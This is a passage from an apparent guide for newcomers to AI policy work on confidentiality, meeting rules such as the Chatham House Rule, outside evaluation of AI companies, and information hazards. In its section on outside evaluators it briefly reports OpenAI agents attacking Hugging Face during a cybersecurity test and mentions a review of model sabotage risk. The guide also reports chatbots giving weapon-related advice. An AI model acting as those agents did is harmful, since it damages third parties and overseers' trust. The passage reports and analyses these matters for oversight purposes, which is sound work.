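- **Whether outside sharing was normal.** Aschenbrenner says that staff did it constantly. He also says that a few dozen former colleagues thought the dismissal absurd, but he is the only source for their reaction.
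- **Whether the security memo led to the dismissal.** He says that OpenAI told him so. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

Aschenbrenner was a newcomer, and the leak remains an allegation. The public knows his version largely because he refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement when he left, which he says cost him equity worth close to a million dollars. A colleague with an equally good defence who had signed might have been unable to give it publicly.

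His career recovered quickly. Two months after the dismissal he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI that went viral. Fortune (2025) reports that he turned its argument into the investment thesis for a hedge fund, which it valued at about $1.5 billion. But he had finished top of his class at Columbia University at 19 and already knew many influential people in the field. A fellow with fewer connections who was dismissed for leaking would find it much harder to get another job, particularly one that required a security clearance.

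### What a mentor could have told him

The most useful advice for Aschenbrenner would have been to get permission in writing. He relied on what colleagues normally did, but that protects an employee only while the company is happy with him. He could have emailed his manager the external version of the document and the names of the three readers. If the manager had agreed, OpenAI would have struggled to call sharing it a leak.

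A mentor could also have read the redacted copy. Aschenbrenner removed the kind of secret an engineer would notice, such as the cluster, but left in a sentence about the company's planning. "I expect AGI by 2028" is a personal forecast, while "we are planning for AGI by 2028" discloses what an employer believes. Where OpenAI had already published the point, he could have linked to the announcement and used its wording. Listing the readers' names at the top of the file would have spared him the accusation that he was unforthcoming.

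After the formal warning he needed different advice, because a warning gives an employer a reason to treat the next mistake more severely and can prompt a search for earlier ones. A mentor might have told him to list the documents he had shared outside the company, ask in writing which policy conversations it objected to, and consult an employment lawyer. He says that before his dismissal he had a chat with a lawyer that quickly turned adversarial. Someone in a first or second job may not realise that a company's lawyer represents the company.

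The memo to the board is harder to judge. Patel suggested that a defender of OpenAI might say Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but he pointed out that a board needs such information to do its job. A cautious mentor would probably have suggested asking the company's top lawyer how to raise a concern with the board. If that led nowhere, sending the memo anyway was defensible, provided Aschenbrenner understood the risk.

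Better habits might not have saved his job. By his own account, he had raised security concerns repeatedly and not always diplomatically, refused to sign the staff letter during the board crisis of November 2023, and pressed leaders to keep the company's public commitments. He thinks it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part with him over those disagreements. Careful handling of the document would have removed the reason OpenAI gave employees for dismissing him, and left him with a cleaner reputation if the company had dismissed him anyway.

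### Trouble without a leak

Helen Toner ran into a different problem while she was a researcher at Georgetown University and a member of OpenAI's board. In October 2023 she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, for initially holding back its chatbot Claude.

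Futurism, citing The New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded Toner by email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. Fortune (2024) quotes Toner telling a podcast in 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner resigned.

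It is unclear how much the paper contributed to Altman's firing. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI* treats it as one of the main causes from Toner's point of view, but Toner herself describes years of distrust that reached a crisis with the dispute over the paper.

Nobody has shown that the paper disclosed anything confidential. Altman complained that a director had criticised her own company. The complaint had some merit, since an investigator might read a director's criticism as an admission. But if researchers had to stop publishing about AI companies whenever they joined a board, the companies could silence critics by appointing them.

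A newcomer faces a smaller version of this problem when her think tank tests a company's model and she wants to publish an unfavourable comparison with a competitor's. She should disclose the think tank's relationship with the company in the paper and warn the company shortly before publication, without asking permission. She should tell her manager before she starts writing, because the company may call the manager first.

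People can misuse a secret without telling anyone. OpenAI's dismissal of an unnamed employee over prediction markets, for example, became public in February 2026. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced the dismissal to staff in an internal message. According to Slashdot, quoting Wired, OpenAI's policies forbid employees to use confidential information for personal gain and specifically mention prediction markets.

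Gizmodo reports that Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known prediction markets, courted people who had inside information, arguing that their bets make prices more informative. This encouragement doesn't release anyone from an employment contract. Most agreements restrict using information as well as disclosing it, so newcomers should check their own.

### Why more outsiders hold company secrets

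Some policy people now see confidential company material daily, because companies invite outside evaluators to test models and check safety claims. The terms used to be very restrictive. METR describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as "all under NDA", with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

METR's access has since grown. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For a later report on the model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were sound. After METR evaluated GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato publicly listed the kinds of material METR had withheld, including some long extracts of the model's reasoning.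 He said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. The investigation that followed gave outsiders greater access to a company's private records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail the terms the three investigators worked under. Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

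OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI set the range of dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

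They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI agreed at the start that they could publish the scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. Their private report quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so they paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. They stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

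The investigators also admitted that they had felt pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR made a similar admission about its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. These admissions alert readers that both reports may have left something out, though readers cannot tell how much.

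METR wants more access than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for extended periods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people, that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said its practice was to redact confidential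 information.

Later that month Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
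| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, after redactions that the evaluator may publicly dispute |
| Third, so far only METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

The first level gives Anthropic a veto, and the company defends this as a way to build a working relationship with new evaluators. That is a reasonable way to begin, but a report that needed the company's approval deserves less weight than one that didn't. It also matters who pays the evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

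METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its researchers can open transcripts only from models they are authorised to see, and that most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. A new researcher may therefore be unable to discuss a result with a colleague who lacks the same authorisation. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and one proposal would bar people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Before accepting a job with such restrictions, a newcomer should ask whether they continue after she leaves and whether she may still write about the company under her own name.

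### A capability learned at dinner

A newcomer who works on cybersecurity policy has dinner with a friend from an AI company. The friend mentions that the company's next model, which is still unannounced, broke into a simulated corporate network without human help. The newcomer has not signed a confidentiality agreement, and on Thursday she is meeting a Senate staffer to discuss this risk.

At the table she can ask whether the result is public. If he says no, she should change the subject, even though the natural response is to ask how long it took and what safeguards were on. Each answer would disclose more, and he could lose his job for it. She might say, "You probably shouldn't tell me more, since I write about this."

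Afterwards she should keep the claim out of her notes and her office chat. She faces some legal risk even though she never signed an agreement, because US trade secret law can apply to someone who passes on a secret knowing that it came from a person with a duty to protect it. One vague sentence about a test result may not qualify as a trade secret, and a company would be unlikely to sue over it, but a detailed memo to a competitor would be much riskier.

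The newcomer's manager doesn't need to know what the friend said. But if she is about to publish a forecast of what the company's next model can do, she can say that she has heard something in confidence and would like a colleague to take over. Otherwise she can carry on with work she had already planned, as long as a public source supports each claim about the company.

Thursday's meeting is the hardest part, because the information seems useful and the staffer would probably welcome it. But if she tells the staffer "I hear the next model can do this on its own", the company could hear about it within a day. Perhaps only a few dozen people know the result, so the company might trace the remark to her friend. The claim is also weak evidence, since her friend may have seen one successful run out of fifty, or a test with the defences switched off. She can instead discuss the published tests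 of current models and suggest that the staffer ask every major developer what its unreleased models can do, which is worth asking whether or not her friend is right.

Some would call this too cautious, since lawmakers need to know about dangerous capabilities before release. The objection is strongest if the company is hiding a serious danger from people it has a duty to inform. Even then, passing on a remark from dinner is a poor way to report the danger. Her friend has seen the evidence and can explain it, and as an employee he may have legal protection that she lacks. She can help him find a lawyer who knows those protections before he tells anyone else.

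## Meeting rules: the Chatham House Rule, background and off the record

Closed meetings, unlike dinners with friends, usually have agreed terms for how remarks may be used. But the host may state them in a single phrase, such as "Chatham House rules apply" or "this is on background", which people in the room often understand differently.

### The wording of the Chatham House Rule

Chatham House, a London think tank formally called the Royal Institute of International Affairs, devised the Rule in 1927 and revised it in 1992 and 2002. Under the current text, published on its website, participants "are free to use the information received" but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of anyone else who attends. A host can apply the Rule to all or part of a meeting.

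Under the Chatham House Rule, a newcomer may publish an argument she heard at a meeting, put it in a memo or change her own position because of it. But writing "A Commerce Department official argued for a delay" breaks the Rule, even if hundreds of officials fit the description, because it gives the speaker's affiliation. Writing "Ana was there but didn't speak" also breaks it, because it identifies a participant.

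Some people make the opposite mistake and repeat nothing. *Chatham House Rule explained*, by the communications consultancy Wadds, says it is wrong to think that nobody may report the content of a meeting held under the Rule. It adds that participants may name themselves as the source of their own comments.

There are few formal penalties for breaking the Rule. Chatham House (2001) said it could discipline its own members for a breach, but that many other organisations had no sanctions and relied on people to see the Rule as morally binding.

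### Two versions in circulation

The 2001 statement contains the 1992 wording, which also barred participants from mentioning "that the information was received at a meeting of the Institute". The current text has no such clause, but old copies survive. *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, still tells participants not to disclose that information came from the meeting. A history of the Rule that stops at 1992, as this one does, is a useful sign that a copy is out of date.

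If an invitation says "Chatham House rules apply" without a link, guests can disagree about what they may publish, and each can point to a real text or a common understanding. Suppose that a week after the meeting one guest publishes a post that begins "At a workshop on AI testing last week, several people argued that...". He learned the current wording and believes he has kept to the Rule. Another guest, who learned the 1992 wording, believes the post breaks it. A third remembers that the Institute used to call meetings under the Rule "strictly private" and thinks the first guest should have published nothing at all.

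Chatham House calls the Rule a "pre-agreed guide", so the version the host circulated should apply. If the host circulated none, the current wording is the natural default. In ten seconds, a host can read the Rule aloud and add "and you may say that you heard it here", or "please don't mention this workshop". If the host doesn't, a newcomer can ask, which is less awkward at the start of a meeting than after someone has posted about it.

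### Terms that journalists use

People in policy work also borrow terms from journalism, often without knowing that journalists define them differently. The first four rows below use definitions published by the Associated Press (2024), a major news agency.

| Term | May the listener publish the content? | What may the listener say about the source? |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | The person's name |
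| On background | Yes, on conditions negotiated with the source | Usually a description of the person's position |
| Deep background | Yes | Nothing |
| Off the record | No | Nothing |
| Chatham House Rule, current wording | Yes | That it came from the meeting, without names, affiliations or attendance |
| Chatham House Rule, 1992 wording | Yes | Nothing, not even that it came from the meeting |
| "Private" | No standard meaning | No standard meaning |

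Other guides define these terms differently. Media Helping Media's *Interviewing off the record* describes background information as material that informs reporters' understanding but that they may not quote directly. A newcomer who assumes that meaning could be surprised when an Associated Press story quotes her as "a researcher at a policy institute". According to the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports*, some newsrooms treat "not for attribution" as another name for background, while others distinguish the two.

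"Off the record" causes the most trouble because its meaning varies. The Associated Press won't publish off-the-record information but lets its reporters pursue it with other sources. The US State Department's press office says that reporters may not use it in any way, according to Oxford University Press' *Levels of attribution*. If three people know that an agency has shelved a rule and one tells a reporter off the record, the reporter may feel free to phone the other two. Newcomers should therefore never tell a reporter, on any terms, something they were told in confidence.

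The labels also fit poorly when neither person is a journalist. A newcomer who hears something "off the record" from a Senate staffer wasn't planning to publish it, but she does need to know whether she may tell her manager or act on it, and she can ask the staffer.

### Agreeing terms before speaking

Journalists treat a conversation as on the record from the moment they identify themselves, unless both sides agree otherwise. In 2017 Anthony Scaramucci, a week into his job as White House communications director, criticised colleagues in a phone call with a reporter from *The New Yorker*. As News Literacy Matters' *Q* (2023) explains, he assumed he was speaking anonymously but had not arranged it. He was out of the job four days later. If a senior official whose work was dealing with the press could make this mistake, a first-year fellow easily can too. The same guide describes people who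 email a reporter a statement marked "on background" and wrongly assume that the label binds the reporter, who never agreed to it.

The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* advises reporters to drop the labels and describe the agreement in ordinary words, because even experienced journalists disagree about what the labels mean. A newcomer can do the same by asking, "Before I answer, can we agree that you may use this but will describe me only as 'a researcher who follows the bill', without naming my employer?" She should wait for a yes before answering.

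A reporter who agrees to anonymity is promising less than many people expect. At the Associated Press, a manager must know who the source is, and the story must explain why the person wanted anonymity. The agency also uses anonymous sources only for information, so it won't use a newcomer's unnamed opinion of a bill. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative tells reporters to keep the right to name a source elsewhere in the same article, for example in a list of people who went on a trip. But it also warns them that an agreement with a source can be a legally binding contract.

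An off-the-record agreement binds only the people who make it. Poynter (2018) defends Jonathan Swan, a reporter who published an account of an off-the-record White House session that he had not attended. Swan thought that a reporter who gets newsworthy information from a meeting he didn't attend should report it. Anyone who attends a closed meeting can therefore become a source for a reporter who never agreed to its rules.

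If a staffer says "that was off the record, by the way" after he has finished speaking, a reporter may refuse, and often should if the speaker is powerful. But a newcomer at a think tank has no duty to publish and will usually do better to honour the request.

### How a summary gives a speaker away

Leaving out names is often not enough to keep speakers anonymous. In the guidance for an ammonia energy conference that AEA's *Chatham House Rule* (2024) reproduces, participants are asked not to do anything that identifies who said what, "either explicitly or implicitly".

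Suppose 12 people attend a workshop on a bill that would require outside testing of AI models: one Senate staffer, two employees of different AI companies, two federal agency officials, three academics and four think-tank researchers. One of the researchers, a newcomer, writes a summary. She should assume that some readers know who attended, if only because the other participants will read it. For each sentence, she can count how many attendees fit her description of the speaker, then how many could plausibly have made the remark.

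| Draft sentence | People the label fits | Plausible speakers | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senate staffer said the bill is two votes short." | 1 | 1 | Leave it out, or ask him |
| "A company employee said outside testing would delay launches by six weeks." | 2 | 2 | "Participants discussed how far outside testing might delay launches." |
| "One participant said the chair will drop the licensing section." | 12 | 1 | Leave it out, or cite a public source |
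| "Both company employees opposed licensing." | 2 | 2 | "Some participants opposed licensing." |
| "Someone from government doubted that agencies could hire enough testers." | 3 | 3 | "One participant doubted that agencies could hire enough testers." |
| "One participant wanted testers to publish their methods." | 12 | 12 | No change |

The sentence about the chair could identify the staffer under any label, even "one participant", which fits all 12, because only the staffer was likely to know the chair's plans.

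Either of two company employees could plausibly have said the sentence about launch delays, so the one who didn't say it knows that the other did, and the two may work for competitors. The rewrite protects the speaker but omits the six-week figure, which was the most useful part. If the newcomer needs the figure, she can ask the speaker whether she may use it and how to describe him.

Writing "Both company employees opposed licensing" in a summary reveals each employee's position to anyone who knows who attended. "Everyone agreed" does the same for all 12 attendees. Linking remarks is just as risky. Suppose five people in the room have tested models and four have worked in Congress, but only one has done both. A remark about having tested models and another about having worked in Congress are harmless on their own, but they identify that person if the summary attributes both to "the same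 participant".

There is no standard number of people who must plausibly have said something before it is safe to report. The Continuity Forum's *The Chatham House Rule explained*, for instance, promises to leave out of its materials anything that could reasonably help identify a contributor, and "someone from government" would fail that test. The simplest habit is to call everyone "a participant", so that only the content of a remark can hint at who made it. A newcomer should also leave out pronouns, job histories and memorable phrases.

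This anonymity has drawbacks. Kendra Albert, a lawyer who writes about technology policy, points out that a speaker's background can matter to the meaning of a remark, especially where few Black, Latinx and Indigenous people are in the room. The fewer there are, the more likely it is that mentioning a speaker's background will identify them. Albert also objects that the Rule offers people information in place of credit for their ideas. That objection is fairly strong for newcomers, whose best idea may reappear in a senior person's paper as something "participants suggested". A newcomer can publish her argument under her own name and tell the host that she is happy for others to credit her.

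### Posts, photographs and notes

In principle, the current Rule allows posting during a meeting, but the time of a post can identify a speaker. If the agenda has one person talking from 10:00 to 10:30, a post at 10:20 points to that person however carefully the newcomer words it. She can wait until the evening and group the points by subject. If the host is using the 1992 wording, she should leave out the event's name and hashtag as well.

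AEA's guidance says that nobody should circulate the list of participants outside the meeting, although organisers may need to name speakers in publicity beforehand. If the publicity names three speakers, a report that "one speaker argued" something narrows the source to at most three people. A group photograph also shows who attended, and a picture of a table may show name cards or a laptop screen. Hosts who want a photograph can take it before the discussion starts and let people step out of it.

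Meeting transcription software is harder to manage, because many tools label each speaker by default and send the transcript to everyone on the invitation. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, the working practice of an environmental think tank in Washington, offers a reasonable model. RFF records confidential meetings only to help with notes, and neither its staff nor its AI tools record who spoke or where they work. It shares the notes only with participants who ask. It also limits emailing agendas and speaker lists so that people can't forward them. A newcomer who wants to use her own transcription tool should ask the host first, and in some places the law requires everyone's consent to a recording.

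### Reporting back to an employer

Managers usually send junior staff to meetings to find out what other organisations think. The Rule has no exception for colleagues, so a newcomer may tell her manager that "some people expect the licensing section to go" but not that the Senate staffer does. RFF says participants value the Rule because it helps them learn where other organisations stand, but a newcomer can't tell her manager which organisation holds which view.

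Many people do tell their manager who was there, and some hosts expect it, but nobody can tell which ones do. A newcomer can ask at the start, "Is it all right to tell my team who attended?" If she forgot, she should organise her memo by issue and leave people out. The memo may also reach more people than she intends, particularly if she works for a government office whose records the public can request.

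### Benoît Cœuré's dinner speech

The Rule protects speakers but does nothing for people who were not invited. On May 18, 2015, Benoît Cœuré, an executive board member of the European Central Bank (ECB), spoke at a dinner in a London hotel after an academic conference. The Irish Times' *O'Reilly challenges ECB for disclosing bond plans over dinner* reports that one of the organisers was a research centre funded by the hedge fund Brevan Howard. Cœuré told the guests, who included bankers and hedge fund managers, that the ECB would buy somewhat more bonds in May and June because trading is thin in the summer.

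The ECB published the speech the next morning, and the euro fell by more than 1.5%. ForexLive's *Traders pissed off as Coeure ECB speech delivered in private* (2015) quotes the ECB's spokesman on the terms. The speech was under the Chatham House Rule, and the ECB wouldn't normally have published it, but had meant to publish this one as Cœuré spoke. A procedural error delayed it. These terms don't fit together well, since a speech published under Cœuré's name on the ECB's website needs no anonymity.

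EUobserver reports that the euro was already falling as Cœuré spoke and takes this as a sign that people in the room used the information, though a falling price doesn't show who was selling. Trading on the information wouldn't have broken the Rule, which lets participants use what they hear, so any limit on trading would have had to come from the law.

In a letter to the European Ombudsman, who had asked for an explanation, the ECB (2015) argued that the news was already public. Its weekly figures had shown purchases of €13.7 billion in each of the two weeks before the speech, up from €10 billion the week before that. This defence is only partly convincing, because the figures showed that buying had risen, but not why, or that it would stay higher through June. The market's reaction also suggests that investors learned something from the text.

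The ECB admitted the delay but denied that Cœuré, a senior official, had disclosed anything confidential. It stopped sending speeches to selected journalists an hour early. It later adopted principles for its board members' outside communication, which the European Ombudsman (2015) welcomed, but private briefings continued.

Some AI policy news, such as the date of a new chip export control, could give people who hear it early a financial advantage. A newcomer who organises a closed meeting should ask officials beforehand not to announce such news there. If an official does so anyway, she can ask the official's office to publish it that day.

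### Closed and quiet meetings in Congress

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office, names and quotes both members and panelists, including a Republican who asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The article doesn't state the meeting's terms, but the open quotation makes a non-attribution rule very unlikely. "Quietly" in the headline seems to mean that Congress was busy with Iran and surveillance law that day and few people noticed, rather than that the meeting was confidential.

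Senator Bernie Sanders held a closed briefing on September 16. A week earlier, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Sanders's letter to senators called it "a private briefing" and named three of the people who would attend: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in AI research; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on NBC News, there was no transcript or sworn testimony because it was a briefing and not a formal hearing, and the public knows about it from what participants told reporters afterwards.

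None of these accounts mentions the Chatham House Rule or an off-the-record agreement. The only reported condition is that the meeting was "private". The Rule would have allowed advance publicity for the speakers and Hinton's public comments on his own views. But NBC reported that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, and any participant who told reporters that would have broken the Rule by revealing who attended. Since the meeting was described only as "private", it is hard to say whether anyone broke a promise.

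The accounts even differ on what was said inside the briefing. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton warned in the briefing that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, while HuffPost Greece reports that he gave the warning to reporters afterwards. Both rely on NBC. The difference matters little for Hinton, who was free to repeat his own remarks, but it would matter to a senator whose question in the room appeared in the press.

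Two days before Sanders's briefing, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had demanded a classified briefing on AI testing and cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The law on government secrets would have governed what people could repeat from a classified briefing, whatever the invitation said. A junior aide at Sanders's briefing had only the word "private" to go on. She could safely repeat what Hinton told the press, but should have asked Sanders's office before repeating anything a senator said there.

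## Deciding whether publishing something could cause harm

Even when no law, contract or meeting rule forbids a newcomer to publish something, she may have reason to hold it back because a reader could use it to hurt people. Most policy papers contain no such information. The problem arises mainly in work on biology and cybersecurity, where a paper written to warn officials about a weakness can also help an attacker find it.

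### Four information hazards in policy writing

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set aside false information because its dangers are more obvious. He listed more than thirty types of hazard. Four matter most to people who write about policy, and a surprise party can illustrate all four.

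| Type | What creates the risk | At a surprise party | In policy writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The guest of honour sees the time and address | Instructions, computer code or a list of unrepaired weaknesses |
| Idea hazard | A general idea without the details | She hears that a friend is planning something, and works out the rest | News that an attack most people thought impossible has worked |
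| Attention hazard | Pointing to something already available | The date is in a shared calendar that she never opens, until a friend asks her not to open it | Singling out the one public finding that worries experts most |
| Signalling hazard | What a message reveals about its sender | A guest who boasts of knowing the secret shows that he can't keep one | Writing on a subject that attracts cranks, and looking like one |

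Policy writers are most likely to create attention hazards, because their job is to draw attention to problems. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought such weapons useful and began its own programme. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme too. In both cases, the information that caused harm was a government's stated position or fear, not a scientific secret.

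Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Signalling hazards mostly hurt the writer, but society also loses if able researchers avoid an important subject to protect their reputations. People take this risk when they say openly how dangerous they think AI is. The risk is seldom a good reason not to write about a subject, though it does justify writing carefully.

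Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it didn't exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people hold the same sensitive draft, and any of them could publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will publish too often even if every member is acting for the common good. The most optimistic member is the one who publishes, and although a group's average judgement tends to improve as the group grows, its most optimistic judgement gets further from the truth.

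Suppose that publishing a draft would do more harm than good. Ten people have it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65%.

If six of the ten must agree before anyone publishes, the chance that exactly six make the mistake is 210 × 0.1^6 × 0.9^4, or about 0.014%, where 210 is the number of ways to pick six people from ten. Adding the chances for seven or more brings the total to about 0.015%, or roughly one in 6,800.

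Both figures assume that the ten people make their mistakes independently. In practice they may have read the same papers, trained with the same mentor or asked the same expert. The next table shows what happens if the ten share one judgement on half of all drafts, and if they share one on every draft.

| How the ten judge | Chance of a harmful release if anyone may publish | Chance if six of ten must agree |
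|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 65% | 0.015% |
| With one shared judgement half the time | 38% | 5% |
| With one shared judgement every time | 10% | 10% |

When colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, letting each of them decide alone whether to publish is less dangerous, but putting the decision to a vote is much less safe. A vote among like-minded colleagues may therefore protect the public little better than one person's opinion, and a reviewer from outside the group is more useful than a sixth or seventh from inside it.

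The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, and any one of them can stop it, they will block it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. An office that lets any colleague veto a paper replaces a bias toward publishing with a bias toward withholding.

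One publisher can undo everyone else's restraint. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it, arguing that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

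"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several ways to reduce the risk that whoever most overestimates the benefit of publishing goes ahead alone. People can share their evidence and reasoning. They can also follow an existing rule or hold a majority vote, and those who lose can still disagree as long as they comply. If they can't consult one another, each can imagine how a vote would go, or require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting. In the paper's mathematical model, the only person able to act should do so whenever she expects any benefit. When four people are able to act, each should wait until her estimate is one standard deviation above zero, which is about the size of a typical error in such estimates.

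A newcomer can't calculate that for a policy paper, but she can ask a rough version of the question: "If I'm the only one of ten people who thinks the paper is safe to publish, what have the other nine noticed?"

### Reviewing a draft before publication

Suppose a newcomer is writing a paper to persuade Congress to spend more on hospital cybersecurity. A colleague has found that a publicly available AI agent can break into a program that many hospitals use to book appointments. In the draft, the newcomer names the program and describes the flaw.

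She should start by finding out what is already public. The flaw may appear in an old forum post, but her paper would bring it to many more readers. Lewis and colleagues ask how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find adds the most, and that piece may be a practical skill rather than a research result. Collecting scattered facts in one place can also add something, even if each was already public.

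AI companies and biosecurity experts disagree about how much it matters that dangerous information is already public. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, describes experts who tested chatbots and received detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. If so, it had done some of the searching and selecting that an attacker would otherwise have had to do. Experts also said that a biological attack would still take significant expertise, so Relman's experience doesn't show that the chatbot would have made one possible.

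Next she should ask who would gain most from publication. Lewis and colleagues point out that this depends on the likely attackers. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably already know about a weakness that is easy to find, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery may give most of them something they couldn't have found alone. Criminals who attack hospitals include many unskilled attackers. Once the company has repaired the program, the balance shifts toward publishing, because hospitals need to know which update to install.

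The newcomer should also check whether she can make her policy point without the detail. Here she can, by writing that "an AI agent broke into a booking system that many hospitals use". A congressional staffer deciding on a budget needs neither the product's name nor the method. If her argument were that one company refuses to repair its software, she would have to name the company, but she could still leave out how the attack works. She doesn't need a more dramatic demonstration either. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, a guide for people who find gaps in the screening of DNA orders, advises them to take the fewest possible steps towards an actual hazard and warns that acquiring a dangerous biological agent may be a crime even when the aim is to improve security.

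She usually needs to consult only two or three parties: her manager, a security specialist who didn't work on the paper, and the company that makes the program and can fix it. Security researchers commonly give a company a deadline, often about 90 days, before they publish. For a paper on biology, she could ask a biosecurity specialist at a university or a government institute. Anyone who has held a security clearance may also need separate approval from the government.

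Asking for advice can spread the information. She can begin with a question that contains no detail: "I have a paragraph about a flaw in hospital software. Would you read it before I decide whether to keep it?" If the reviewer agrees, she can show that paragraph alone, preferably in person, and ask the reviewer not to pass it on. She should store the paragraph as carefully as a confidential draft bill. Each extra reader could also publish it. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that someone wrongly releases a harmful draft is 41% if five people have it and 65% if ten do. The group should settle who decides, or how many must agree, before anyone gives an opinion.

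Considering whether publication could cause harm works better early. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in mammals. An American government advisory board then recommended against publishing the paper. Researchers declared a moratorium on similar work, and governments and the World Health Organization held meetings about it, all of which publicised the result. Lewis and colleagues say that the arguments for and against publication remain largely unresolved. They advise predicting, before work begins, whether it could produce hazardous information. A policy writer would therefore raise the question before asking a colleague to test the booking system.

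### What institutes and companies publish and hold back

Some of the organisations with the most sensitive results publish a good deal about them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of testing in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other fields. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes publication as a way to build trust and inform debate.

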